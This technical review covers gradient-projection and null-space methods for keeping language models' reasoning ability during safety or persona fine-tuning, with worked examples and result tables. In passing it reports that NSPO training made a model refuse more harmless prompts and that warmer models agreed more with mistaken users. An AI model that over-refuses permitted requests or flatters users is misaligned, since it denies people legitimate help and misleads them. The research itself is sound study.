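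A related rule called gradient surgery projects only when the dot product is negative. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies it separately to each module of a network during reinforcement learning on several kinds of task, including mathematics and chat, and reports better results than training on the tasks in sequence or simply mixing them. Working by module makes sense because agreement in one part of the network can hide a conflict in another when only the overall dot product is checked. However, the training uses mathematics rewards throughout, so it tests combining skills more than preserving one.

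### Curvature and an outdated basis

The guarantee does not account for curvature. If the reference loss has positive curvature h in the direction of the step, the step raises it by about ½η²h‖g̃‖². In the example, with η = 0.01 and h = 10, that is 0.0045, far less than the 0.09 an ordinary step could add when the gradients conflict.

The error grows if the directions are out of date. If one step raises the loss by 0.0045, ten steps in the same direction cover ten times the distance and raise it by a hundred times as much, or 0.45. If the trainer recomputes the reference gradient after every step, the new gradient includes the slope that has started to build, and the next projection removes the part of the update along it. The total rise then stays closer to 0.045. For a fixed number of steps, the error from curvature grows roughly in proportion to K, the number of steps between recomputations.

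### What Adam does to the projection

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each entry. The projected gradient (2, −2, 1) becomes (1, −1, 1), whose dot product with (1, 2, 2) is 1 instead of 0. Without projection, (3, 0, 3) becomes (1, 0, 1), with a dot product of 3. So on this step, the projection removes only two-thirds of the effect on the reference loss.

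Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, studied the case where the trainer removes only a fraction α of the protected component. The gradient in that direction shrinks to 1 − α of its size, but so does the square root of Adam's average of squares. The effective learning rate in the protected direction therefore rises by a factor of

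1/(1 − α),

which cancels the protection. This treats the direction as if it were a single weight, so it is only approximate for real networks. Still, with α = 0.5 the formula predicts a factor of 2, and the researchers measured 2.14.

They then trained a model with 256 million weights on eight kinds of text in turn. The table gives their forgetting score, where lower is better. In the high-overlap series, gradients for the new text often lay along the protected directions.

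| Where the projected gradient goes | Ordinary series | High-overlap series |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (no projection) | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| Both of Adam's averages | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| The average of gradients only, fixed α | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| The average of gradients only, α reduced as overlap grows | 9.1 | 9.4 |

Computing the average of squares from the original gradient more than doubled the benefit in the ordinary series. When overlap was high, the same change did worse than no projection unless α also adapted.

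Another option is to let Adam compute its step and then project the result. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) did this because an agent learning a series of video games forgot the earlier ones when projected gradients went into Adam. In the three-weight example, Adam's step (1, 0, 1) becomes (2/3, −2/3, 1/3), which is perpendicular to the reference gradient again. The drawback is that this step may not lower the safety loss, since the steepest-descent argument applies to the gradient and not to Adam's rescaled version of it.

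This matters for OGPSA because the instructions Sun, Zhang and colleagues published with their code, *OGPSA*, specify AdamW, a variant of Adam, while the paper's algorithm projects the gradient before updating the weights. If the code follows that order, the first-order guarantee holds only loosely in the experiments. OGPSA removes the whole component, so the 1/(1 − α) formula doesn't apply directly, but the leak in the three-weight example still does. Users can check for it by measuring the reference loss during training, which should stay nearly flat.

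### Design and cost of the experiments

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B on refusals written by GPT-4o mini. They used two reference sets of 200 examples each, one from UltraFeedback, a collection of assistant responses with quality ratings, and one from HaluEval, which pairs factual questions with correct and hallucinated answers. Neither set targets mathematics or programming, so the main experiments test whether OGPSA preserves helpfulness and truthfulness. They refreshed the directions every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 in DPO. At the reported batch size, that is about 8 refreshes in an SFT run and 16 in a DPO run.

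| Training | Time | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 h 49 min | 3.97 million |
| SFT with OGPSA | 2 h 56 min | 4.39 million |
| SFT with 10,000 replayed general examples | 4 h 5 min | 25.21 million |

OGPSA took 61% longer than plain SFT but less time than replay. It also needs extra memory, because each protected direction has one entry per model weight, so storing it takes as much space as a frozen copy of the model.

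Each cell in the next table gives the score after ordinary training and then the score with OGPSA. The StrongREJECT column measures safety against jailbreaks.

| Model | Training | GPQA | IFEval | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 24.6, 25.6 | 57.1, 60.3 | 97.3, 94.8 |
| | DPO | 23.6, 23.6 | 41.2, 63.8 | 97.7, 85.9 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 26.9, 28.0 | 43.3, 57.7 | 99.9, 94.5 |
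| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 34.2, 34.7 | 57.3, 63.0 | 90.5, 87.4 |
| | DPO | 31.3, 34.5 | 63.2, 63.4 | 63.6, 72.6 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 31.0, 31.3 | 51.9, 64.0 | 95.5, 97.1 |

The clearest benefit is in following instructions, where IFEval scores rose in all six comparisons and by more than 12 points in three. However, Llama became less safe each time, and the team did not compare checkpoints at equal safety, so weaker safety training may explain part of Llama's gain. Qwen's two DPO results are more convincing because its safety score also improved.

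The GPQA results provide little evidence about whether OGPSA protects reasoning. Llama scored close to chance throughout. Ordinary SFT had not lowered Qwen's score, so there was no loss to prevent. The rise from 34.18 to 34.68 is consistent with three more correct answers in 594 attempts. The 3.2-point gain after DPO is more promising, but its standard error is nearly as large.

### The average gain

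The paper reports an "average gain", which is the mean percentage change from the original model's score across ten tests. For Qwen after SFT, the average gain is 33.91% without OGPSA and 39.06% with it. The last column below shows how much each test contributes to this 5.15-point difference.

| Test | Original | SFT | SFT with OGPSA | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.79 | 3.61 | +8.5 |
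| IFEval | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.03 | +0.9 |
| GPQA | 34.18 | 34.18 | 34.68 | +0.1 |
| StrongREJECT | 44.83 | 90.48 | 87.37 | −0.7 |
| WildChat (refusing toxic requests) | 16.00 | 64.20 | 57.60 | −4.1 |
| The other five tests | | | | +0.5 |

OGPSA has a higher average gain than ordinary SFT only because of SimpleQA. Gains are measured relative to the original model's score, and that model answered only 3.33% of SimpleQA questions correctly. One extra point on SimpleQA therefore adds 3 points to the average gain, about ten times as much as a point on GPQA. Over the other nine tests, the average gain is 46.2% for ordinary SFT and 42.5% with OGPSA.

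With OGPSA, the model answered about 120 more of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions correctly, which is too many to be noise. But SimpleQA measures recall of obscure facts, so a composite score that depends on it cannot show that the model kept its reasoning ability. Sun and colleagues advise reading the individual scores alongside the average.

### The mathematics results

The most direct evidence on reasoning is in the paper's appendix, which reports three mathematics tests for Qwen. In one experiment, the team replaced the usual reference data with 200 GSM8K problems.

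| Training | Reference data | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | no OGPSA | 89.61 | 8.82 | 6.08 |
| | usual | 90.83 | 9.22 | 6.47 |
| | GSM8K | – | 10.98 | 7.65 |
| DPO | no OGPSA | 90.74 | 11.96 | 9.41 |
| | usual | 91.21 | 12.35 | 8.82 |

The AIME percentages are consistent with 510 attempts per test, or 17 for each of the 30 problems. If that was the number of attempts, OGPSA with the usual reference data changed each AIME result by only two or three correct answers, and one of the four changes was a loss. On GSM8K, it added 16 correct answers out of 1,319 after SFT and about 6 after DPO, and these gains could also be due to chance.

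Mathematical reference data seem to have helped more. Over the two AIME tests, the model gave 95 correct answers in 1,020 attempts, compared with 76 after ordinary SFT. The difference is 1.9 percentage points, with a standard error of up to 1.2 from random sampling alone, so the effect may be real, but the experiment needs repeating. The model gave two fewer correct answers on GPQA in the same run.

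The appendix gives no mathematics scores from before safety training, so it does not show whether ordinary SFT lowered them. It may have, since Mou and colleagues' full safety training lowered the same model's MATH-500 score by about 11 points, though with different data. MATH-500 would have suited this model better than AIME, where it fails nine problems in ten. The study includes no programming test and no reasoning model. SAVeR² applies gradient projection to reasoning models, but combines it with replay and new rewards, so we can't tell how much projection contributed to its good results.

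### Reference data and refresh interval

Sun and colleagues also varied the reference data and the refresh interval. These are the results for Qwen after SFT:

| Reference data | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No OGPSA | 90.5 | 0.79 | 57.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.6 | 1.16 | 58.0 |
| HaluEval | 86.1 | 3.70 | 62.9 |
| Both, averaged into one direction | 88.6 | 3.49 | 63.4 |
| Both, as two directions | 87.4 | 3.61 | 63.0 |
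| Both, as two directions, never refreshed | 89.0 | 1.02 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 3.44 | 60.6 |

HaluEval alone gave nearly all the benefit, and UltraFeedback alone gave very little. The paper concludes that the reference data should match the abilities one wants to keep. However, GSM8K's school mathematics problems protected recall of obscure facts almost as well as factual questions did, without reducing safety on StrongREJECT. HaluEval and GSM8K both pair questions with definite answers, so OGPSA may have preserved the habit of giving a definite answer more than any particular knowledge. Training on refusals would weaken that habit. Counting how many SimpleQA questions each model declined to answer would test this explanation.

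The method needs little reference data. With 50 examples per set instead of 200, the final scores were 3.35 on SimpleQA and 61.7 on IFEval. But small differences between these runs mean little, since the score on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers was 89.97 with 150 examples per set and 87.07 with 200.

Most of the protection disappeared when the team computed the directions only once, as one would expect from an outdated basis. But refreshing them every 5 or 15 steps during SFT was no better overall than every 30. The learning rate was only 10⁻⁶, so the weights probably moved little in 30 steps, and a trainer using a higher rate should refresh more often.

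In DPO, refreshing every 2 steps instead of every 10 made the model safer, raising its StrongREJECT score from 65.0 to 80.6, but lowered its IFEval score from 61.9 to 59.9. The first-order argument doesn't predict the safety gain, since projection can only slow the fall of the safety loss. Something other than the removal of conflict must be affecting these runs.

### Orthogonal gradient descent and gradient projection memory

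The idea comes from research on continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in sequence. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019), Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits in five successive tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. After each task they stored 200 gradients and kept later updates perpendicular to them. After the fifth task, accuracy on the first was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% after ordinary training and 93.2% when the network trained on all the tasks together.

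They stored gradients of the network's output for the correct answer rather than gradients of the loss. The loss gradient equals the output gradient multiplied by the error, so on examples the network already gets right it is close to zero and gives little information about what to protect.

OGPSA uses loss gradients, so some data that works well for replay is a poor choice of reference data. The model's own unfiltered responses are familiar text, but their expected gradient is zero at the start of training, so the measured direction would be mostly sampling noise until the model had drifted. Correct solutions from another source give a clearer direction, although part of it reflects that source's style.

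In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved that the method resists forgetting in an idealised setting where the output gradients stay fixed during training. They stress that these gradients change in practice, and the same weakness appeared when Sun and colleagues stopped refreshing their gradients. Farajtabar and colleagues could not refresh theirs because they assumed that the old data would no longer be available, but a safety trainer can do so by keeping a few hundred reasoning problems.

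Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, found a way to avoid storing gradients the size of the whole network. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the gradient for one example is

∇W = δxᵀ,

where δ is the error passed back from later layers. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of x. To protect an old task, one can therefore record the layer's inputs on that task, use singular values to find the few directions that account for most of their size, and put those directions in the columns of a matrix M. The update then uses

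∇W − ∇W M Mᵀ.

An input made up of the protected directions produces the same output from that layer as before, however large the step.

Sun and colleagues compared gradient projection memory with OGPSA on Qwen with SFT. The two methods look about equally good, except on obscure facts, which SimpleQA tests. Gradient projection memory had an average gain of 32.64%, below both OGPSA and ordinary SFT, but the order again depends on SimpleQA. Without it, gradient projection memory gained 43.8% and OGPSA 42.5%. OGPSA scored 34.7 on GPQA against 33.2 for gradient projection memory, a difference of nine answers, and 63.0 on IFEval against 61.9. Gradient projection memory refused more toxic requests in WildChat, 61.6% against 57.6%.

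In *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent variant that redefines perpendicularity by weighting each direction by how strongly it affects the network's predictions. They report strong results on small image tasks, but in Hu and colleagues' high-overlap series the method's forgetting score was 12.8, barely better than the 13.2 without projection.

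### Using gradient projection for a persona

To use OGPSA for a persona, a trainer would project the gradients from persona data, using worked problems in mathematics, science and programming as reference data. This is harder than safety training because a written solution has a tone as well as an argument, and the reference loss rises if the model departs from either. Reference solutions with a neutral tone would therefore make it harder for the model to learn a warm or playful manner, at least in technical answers.

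With a reasoning model, one could compute the reference loss only on the chain of thought, so the tone of the final answer can still change. With an ordinary assistant, one could rewrite the reference solutions in the persona's style and check that each still reaches the right answer. Warm models also made more factual errors and agreed more often with mistaken users, so it makes sense to add factual questions, including some in which the user suggests a wrong answer for the model to correct.

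None of the studies described here has tested projection as a way to protect reasoning during persona training. Azarbal and colleagues tested roughly the reverse in their greatest-common-divisor experiment, where projection did best at preventing sycophancy while the model learned the mathematics. They projected the mathematics gradients away from gradients on examples in which the assistant corrects a user about a capital city. They then passed the projected gradients to the Adam optimizer, whose rescaling could have weakened the protection. Full projection has no adjustable strength, so it produced a single result, whereas a KL penalty gives a range of trade-offs. Removing only a fraction α of the conflicting component would also give a range, since α can be varied.

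Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied how to stop a model from learning a persona. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" responses and examined the gradient with respect to the model's activations instead of its weights. The direction they targeted was a persona vector, the difference between the average activations on responses with and without the trait. Forcing the gradient's component along this vector to be positive or negative changed how much of the trait the model learned, as expected. But two known defences against the trait still worked after the researchers removed the component, one of them less well than before. The direction therefore matters, but it doesn't fully explain how the model acquires or resists the persona. Protecting reasoning with one or two directions may also be incomplete, particularly if the persona data contain no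 long reasoning and the model learns to stop thinking early.

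## Confining updates to directions that reasoning does not use

OGPSA blocks one direction for each set of reference data and leaves all others open. Null-space projection is much stricter. In each layer, it lets the weights change only along input directions that the reference data hardly use.

### The null-space condition

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. The trainer runs the reference data through the original model and stores the layer's input at every token as a column of a matrix K. Training then adds an update Δ to W. If ΔK = 0,

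(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK,

so the layer's output on every stored input stays the same, however large Δ is.

If every layer meets this condition and the other weights stay fixed, the model gives exactly the same next-token probabilities on the reference texts as it did before training. The first layer's outputs on those texts don't change, so the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on up to the last layer. OGPSA's guarantee holds only approximately, and only for small steps.

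K has a column for every token, so it can be enormous. The square matrix KKᵀ has only as many rows and columns as the input has entries, and it contains the information needed. An eigenvector of KKᵀ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. It equals the sum of the squared components of the stored inputs along that direction, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no stored input uses the direction. With the unused directions, each of length 1, as the columns of a matrix Û, the projector is

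P = ÛÛᵀ,

and training uses GP in place of the gradient G.

For example, suppose the stored inputs are (1, 2) and (2, 4). Then KKᵀ has rows (5, 10) and (10, 20). Its eigenvalues are 25, along (1, 2), and 0, along (2, −1). Dividing (2, −1) by its length, √5, gives the single column of Û, and P has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.2). If one row of the gradient is (3, 1), the projected row is (2, −1). Projection reduces the row's dot product with (1, 2) from 5 to 0.

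### Why a threshold is necessary

Real inputs never line up this neatly. If the two inputs were (1.2, 1.9) and (0.8, 2.1), the eigenvalues would be 10 and 0.1. No direction would be completely unused, so P would be zero and the layer could not learn anything. The trainer therefore sets a threshold τ and treats every direction with a smaller eigenvalue as unused. With τ = 1, the projected row is again (2, −1). It changes the outputs on the two inputs by 0.5 and −0.5, whereas the unprojected row (3, 1) would change them by 5.5 and 4.5.

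So the protection is now approximate. Adding up the squared changes over all outputs and stored inputs gives

‖ΔK‖² ≤ τ‖Δ‖²,

which means that a larger update can do more damage. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that handle both images and text: inputs from earlier tasks keep a small component in the approximate null space, so projection limits the interference but does not remove it.

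Adam-NSCL, an earlier method for learning tasks in sequence, sets the threshold relative to the smallest singular value, according to *LibContinual* (2025). Another option is to protect just enough of the strongest directions to account for a chosen share of the inputs' total squared size.

Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, used a share of 99% to measure how many directions reasoning leaves unused. They recorded the inputs of Qwen2.5-3B, already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, while it solved problems. Long solutions contain far more tokens than an input has dimensions, so there is usually no exact null space. The table shows how many directions remained in the approximate null space.

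| Input to | Dimensions | Layer 0 | Layer 12 | Layer 30 | Average of six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention | 2,048 | 1,378 | 755 | 393 | 34% |
| MLP up-projection | 2,048 | 1,037 | 574 | 251 | 29% |
| MLP down-projection | 11,008 | 7,028 | 5,474 | 5,940 | 45% |

On average, many directions are free for updates, though later layers usually have fewer. These directions still contain the remaining 1% of the inputs' squared size, which corresponds to about a tenth of an input's typical length. In most layers, the estimated null space hardly changed beyond about 512 examples. All the examples came from one mathematics dataset, so programming or science might not leave the same directions free.

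### Null-space constrained policy optimization

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied the idea to safety training with GRPO. Their method, NSPO, computes the projectors once, using a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 reference examples of common sense, school mathematics and programming. The model then answers harmful prompts, a safety classifier supplies the reward, and NSPO applies each layer's projector to that layer's gradient. The projection is the same as in gradient projection memory, because removing the used directions leaves only the unused ones.

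NSPO leaves out GRPO's usual KL penalty. Niu and colleagues argue that the penalty pulls the model back towards its original, less safe behaviour, whereas projection cannot reverse the safety gradient. The dot product of the original and projected gradients is

G · GP = ‖GÛ‖² ≥ 0,

so a small enough step does not make the safety loss worse. It may not improve it either, because GÛ is zero when the safety gradient lies entirely in protected directions. Sun and colleagues raise a similar concern about the projection in SAVeR², where a severe conflict with reasoning can remove much of the safety gradient.

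The team trained two ordinary assistants, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on about 11,000 prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. This was 40% of the data, and using all of it made little difference.

### BFPO, a rival that mixes data

One of the methods they compared with NSPO was bi-factorial preference optimization (BFPO), which Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, designed to balance safety and helpfulness without reinforcement learning. Like DPO, it trains on pairs of responses. Let y_h be the more helpful response and y_l the less helpful one, and let s be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The loss is

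L = ( log[π(y_h)/π₀(y_h)] − log[π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)] − t/τ )², with t = 1.5s_h − 0.5s_l − α,

where τ is now a scaling constant. With α = 0.5, the target t is 1 if only the more helpful response is safe, 0.5 if both are safe, −0.5 if neither is, and −1 if only the less helpful one is safe. The model therefore learns to prefer helpful responses when both are safe and unhelpful ones when both are unsafe.

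BFPO's protection for general ability comes partly from its data. The researchers used 30,000 pairs of general responses and 30,000 pairs of safety responses, drawn in batches of equal size. When they instead sampled at random from the combined data, the share of harmless answers to harmful prompts fell from 92.9% to 88.8%, while a helpfulness score rose from 12.8 to 15.6. They also trained only one MLP matrix in each layer and froze the rest, which may also protect old skills. They did not test mathematics or programming, so the results from Niu and colleagues are more informative about reasoning.

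### What the main results show

In the table, the last two columns give the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful response.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | LiveCodeBench | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 81.65 | 74.80 | 37.80 | 24.07 | 13.83 | 41.88 |
| | BFPO | 83.85 | 74.55 | 36.35 | 24.36 | 11.33 | 34.31 |
| | NSPO | 81.96 | 75.05 | 39.00 | 24.05 | 0.50 | 19.54 |
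| Llama 3 8B | None | 75.44 | 27.55 | 5.70 | 13.37 | 7.50 | 34.15 |
| | BFPO | 78.32 | 28.10 | 5.49 | 13.13 | 4.16 | 29.73 |
| | NSPO | 76.42 | 27.10 | 5.00 | 13.43 | 0.18 | 16.81 |

Both methods kept reasoning close to its original level, and NSPO made the models much safer. NSPO's largest loss on any general test was 2.9 points, for Llama on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow everyday instructions.

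Qwen's gains on MATH and OlympiadBench are too small to show that NSPO improves reasoning. The paper gives standard deviations over three runs, but for GSM8K these almost exactly match the sampling error expected from 1,319 questions, so they probably do not measure variation between training runs. In the paper's other experiments, three results for what appear to be nearly identical settings range from 82.0% to 83.1% on GSM8K and from 19.5% to 23.9% on SORRY-Bench, which gives a rough idea of that variation.

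The Qwen results also leave open whether there was any loss to prevent. DPO on the same safety dataset lowered Qwen's MATH score by only 0.5 points, and it did not make the model safer on HarmBench. The same training hurt Llama more, lowering its GSM8K score from 75.4% to 62.6% and its MATH score from 27.6% to 22.9%, while NSPO preserved both. But DPO used the dataset's responses while NSPO used the model's own, and on-policy data already reduces forgetting, so isolating the effect of projection requires comparing NSPO with GRPO.

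### Projection compared with a KL penalty

Niu and colleagues trained both models with ordinary GRPO, with GRPO without the KL penalty, and with NSPO. GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but substantially reduced their general ability, while models trained with the penalty kept their ability but ended up much less safe. NSPO avoided most of the loss in both safety and ability. The paper shows these results only in a chart, so the size of each difference is hard to judge.

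This is the best evidence that the projection itself protects ability, because GRPO without the penalty differs only in lacking the projection. The evidence that projection beats a KL penalty is weaker, because the paper reports results for only one penalty strength, which it gives as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. A weaker penalty might have kept most of the ability with less loss of safety.

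The penalty also applied to the safety prompts, where it directly opposes learning to refuse, while the projectors came from general tasks. A fairer comparison would test several penalty strengths and apply the penalty to the same 1,000 reference examples, much as *ThinkSafe* applied its penalty to harmless prompts.

NSPO trains faster than GRPO with the penalty because it does not need to run the original model alongside the new one. A training step on Qwen took 102 seconds with NSPO, compared with 129 for GRPO with the penalty and 94 without it. Peak memory use rose from about 69 to 72 gigabytes. To limit the increase, the team kept the projectors in ordinary memory and moved them to the graphics processor one layer at a time. For wide inputs, the projectors can be larger than the weights they protect. In Fang and colleagues' smaller model, a down-projection has about 23 million weights,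 but its full projector would have 121 million entries.

### How much reference data to use

Using more reference examples should protect reasoning ability better but make safety harder to learn, because it leaves fewer directions free for the update. Niu and colleagues report this pattern for Qwen. The table averages their published scores for each number of examples.

| Reference examples | Seven general tests | OlympiadBench | Harmful responses, six tests |
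|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 58.8 | 36.4 | 4.1 |
| 1,024 | 59.3 | 38.5 | 4.9 |
| 1,536 | 59.4 | 38.5 | 4.8 |
| 2,048 | 59.2 | 38.5 | 4.5 |

Going from 512 to 1,024 examples fits the pattern, but adding more does not, since ability levelled off and safety improved slightly. All the differences are small compared with the variation between similar runs. The trade-off is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Raising the threshold a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, also had little effect. The general average fell from 59.3 to 59.1, and harmful responses from 4.7% to 4.2%.

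NSPO's fixed threshold may cause some of the trade-off. KKᵀ is a sum over tokens, so doubling the data roughly doubles every eigenvalue and pushes more directions above the threshold, even if the new examples use no new directions. Dividing KKᵀ by the number of tokens, or setting the threshold as a share of the total as Fang and colleagues did, would avoid this.

### Whether NSPO "preserves" ability

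Niu and colleagues state that they prove NSPO preserves the model's core capabilities. The equation guarantees only that outputs on the stored inputs stay the same, provided that the update lies exactly in the null space of those inputs. In the two-dimensional example, a new input of (2, −1) would have no protection, because the projected row changes the output on it by 5, as much as the original row does. A new problem is protected only to the extent that its inputs use the same directions as the reference data.

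The experiments suggest that this holds for a fairly wide range of problems. Qwen scored 74.9% on MATH with projectors built only from programming examples, compared with 75.1% for mathematics examples and 75.5% for common-sense examples. Perhaps all kinds of text use much the same strong directions, or perhaps the choice of directions matters little and any projector that removes as many would have helped. Training with random projectors of the same size would distinguish these explanations.

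The condition may not hold even on the reference data. The threshold allows some leakage, and Adam's rescaling could add more, as it can with OGPSA, though the published settings do not name the optimizer. Those settings do include weight decay, which shrinks all weights regardless of direction, but only by about one part in 100 million per step.

In the high-overlap series from Hu and colleagues, Adam-NSCL was one of the projection methods that led to almost as much forgetting as training without protection. Replaying 0.5% of the old text worked better, reducing the forgetting score from 13.2 without protection to 11.6. These experiments did not involve safety training, but they are a reason to check whether updates still stay within the intended directions after the optimizer processes them.

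One can check directly whether the condition holds by multiplying the difference between the trained and original weights by K. Niu and colleagues instead drew two-dimensional maps of the model's activations before and after training. On general prompts, Qwen's activations shifted about as much with NSPO as with the KL penalty, and they shifted more when training used neither. If the condition held exactly for those prompts, the activations would not have shifted. Such maps distort distances, so they can't show how serious the shift was.

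### An outside comparison

In *PolicyAlign*, a separate team, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), tested NSPO on three assistants, including Qwen2.5-7B again. They compared it with their own method, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is given a written safety policy and the student is not. They also tested GRPO with a reward model that is given the policy. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The ability score is the mean of MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH-500, and the attack column is the average success rate on four sets of harmful requests.

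| Training | Ability | MATH-500 | Attacks | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.79 | 53.4 | 31.52 | 94.4 |
| SFT | 38.04 | 40.4 | 8.03 | 81.6 |
| GRPO | 43.62 | 52.4 | 7.50 | 82.0 |
| NSPO | 43.58 | 52.6 | 8.15 | 84.8 |
| PolicyAlign | 44.58 | 54.2 | 6.95 | 88.8 |

SFT lowered the MATH-500 score by 13 points at about the same level of safety, so this time there was a clear loss to avoid. NSPO and GRPO avoided it equally well, and their ability scores were also within half a point of each other on the other two models, which had 3 and 14 billion weights. The paper does not give the settings for either method, so the GRPO runs may have included a KL penalty. The result supports on-policy training more clearly than it supports projection.

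NSPO also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell by almost 10 points. None of the 14 tests in the original NSPO paper specifically measures this problem. *PolicyAlign* limited responses in its tests to 1,024 tokens, which probably explains the low MATH-500 scores and makes the comparison a poor guide to long reasoning.

### Reasoning models and personas

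None of the models in these NSPO experiments is a reasoning model. Niu and colleagues set a maximum length of 512 tokens in training, far too short for a reasoning model's solutions to competition problems. Applying NSPO to such a model would require storing inputs from its own complete solutions, including the points where it checks its work or changes approach. These inputs might use more directions than short answers do, leaving fewer for safety updates. But projection might also help prevent the model from learning to shorten its reasoning, because it limits changes to the model's predictions at each step of the stored solutions.

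As with OGPSA, a persona is harder to train because the condition preserves the tone of the reference texts along with their reasoning. Storing inputs only from the chain of thought would again leave the final answer freer to change, but the model could still have trouble learning the persona if ordinary conversation uses many of the same directions as the chain of thought. Before training, one could measure what fraction of the persona gradient remains after projection in each layer.

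## Low-rank variants that protect chosen directions

Null-space projection needs a large projector for every layer and applies it at every training step. Plain low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less memory and compute, but it doesn't keep the correction away from directions the model uses for reasoning. Several methods combine the two. They choose which directions to protect based on either a layer's inputs or the singular values of its weights. Some keep the correction away from those directions throughout training, while others only make sure it starts away from them.

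The studies in this section fine-tuned models for mathematics, programming, common sense, tool use or new facts. None trained a model for safety or a persona, and only some tested whether the models kept their reasoning ability.

### Choosing only the starting point

In plain LoRA, B starts at zero, so the correction BA does too. MiLoRA, as Fang and colleagues describe it, starts from part of the existing weights instead. It splits the matrix into

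W = W_main + B₀A₀,

where B₀A₀ contains the r pieces of W with the smallest singular values. W_main stays frozen, and training changes B and A, starting from B₀ and A₀. The hope is that the weakest directions matter least to old skills. But nothing confines B and A to those directions once training begins.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Null*, choose the starting point from a layer's inputs. They run reference data through the model, find the r input directions that the data use least, and put them in the columns of a matrix U. The part of W that acts on these directions is WUUᵀ, which they factor as

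WUUᵀ = B₀A₀.

They freeze the remainder, W − B₀A₀. Because A₀ responds only to nearly unused directions, A₀X ≈ 0 for the reference inputs X.

The method has two versions. Version 1 trains both B and A, so A starts at A₀ but can drift towards directions that the reference data use. Version 2 keeps A fixed at A₀ and trains only B. The total change to the layer is (B − B₀)A₀, which barely affects the layer's output on the reference inputs throughout training.

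Tang and colleagues studied the reverse of the problem in this report. They trained models on mathematics, programming or instructions and tested whether the models retained factual knowledge. The reference data were 256 factual questions from NQ Open. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after training on mathematics.

| Training | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 18.8 | – |
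| Full | 46.6 | 3.2 | 50.6 |
| Plain LoRA | 46.0 | 1.2 | 43.0 |
| LoRA-Null, version 1 | 50.0 | 8.0 | 44.4 |
| LoRA-Null, version 2 | 51.2 | 9.7 | 45.0 |

Both versions beat plain LoRA on every test, and version 2 kept slightly more knowledge. But even version 2 lost about half the original score on NQ Open, the source of its reference data. The r least-used directions may still carry some information, or the model may have learned to phrase its answers differently, which would lower the score because the test counts only exact matches.

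Choosing the directions did not always preserve more knowledge than setting them at random. After training on code, Llama 3 8B scored 15.9% on NQ Open, a test of factual knowledge, when A was frozen at random values, compared with 12.8% for version 2. But the random version learned less about coding, scoring 40.4% on HumanEval compared with 45.7%.

### Null-Basis LoRA

Null-Basis LoRA (NB-LoRA), which Fang and colleagues published in September 2026, builds the null-space condition into the form of the correction. The trainer finds the approximate null space of a layer's inputs during reasoning, using the 99% threshold, and puts its k free directions in the columns of a matrix N. The update is

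ΔW = BCNᵀ.

N stays fixed, and training changes only B and C. Nᵀx gives the components of an input x along the free directions, C combines them into r numbers, and B turns those into a change in the output. During reasoning, Nᵀx is close to zero, so the output hardly changes, whatever B and C contain.

In LoRA-Null's second version, the correction can respond only to the r directions chosen at the start, whereas training in NB-LoRA can choose any r combinations of all k free directions. An MLP up-projection in Qwen2.5-3B has about 600 free directions on average, so a rank-16 correction can draw on far more directions in NB-LoRA than the 16 that LoRA-Null's second version fixes.

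This form also avoids the leak that Adam can cause with projected gradients, because the update stays in the span of the columns of N for any values of B and C. The protection is still approximate because the null space is approximate.

### NB-LoRA compared with six other methods

Fang and colleagues started with two models already trained on mathematics with GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH dataset and Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned separate copies of each on eight commonsense tasks, such as choosing the most likely ending for a short description. Each training response was one line naming the correct option. For NB-LoRA, they took the reference inputs from 512 examples of the model's mathematics training data.

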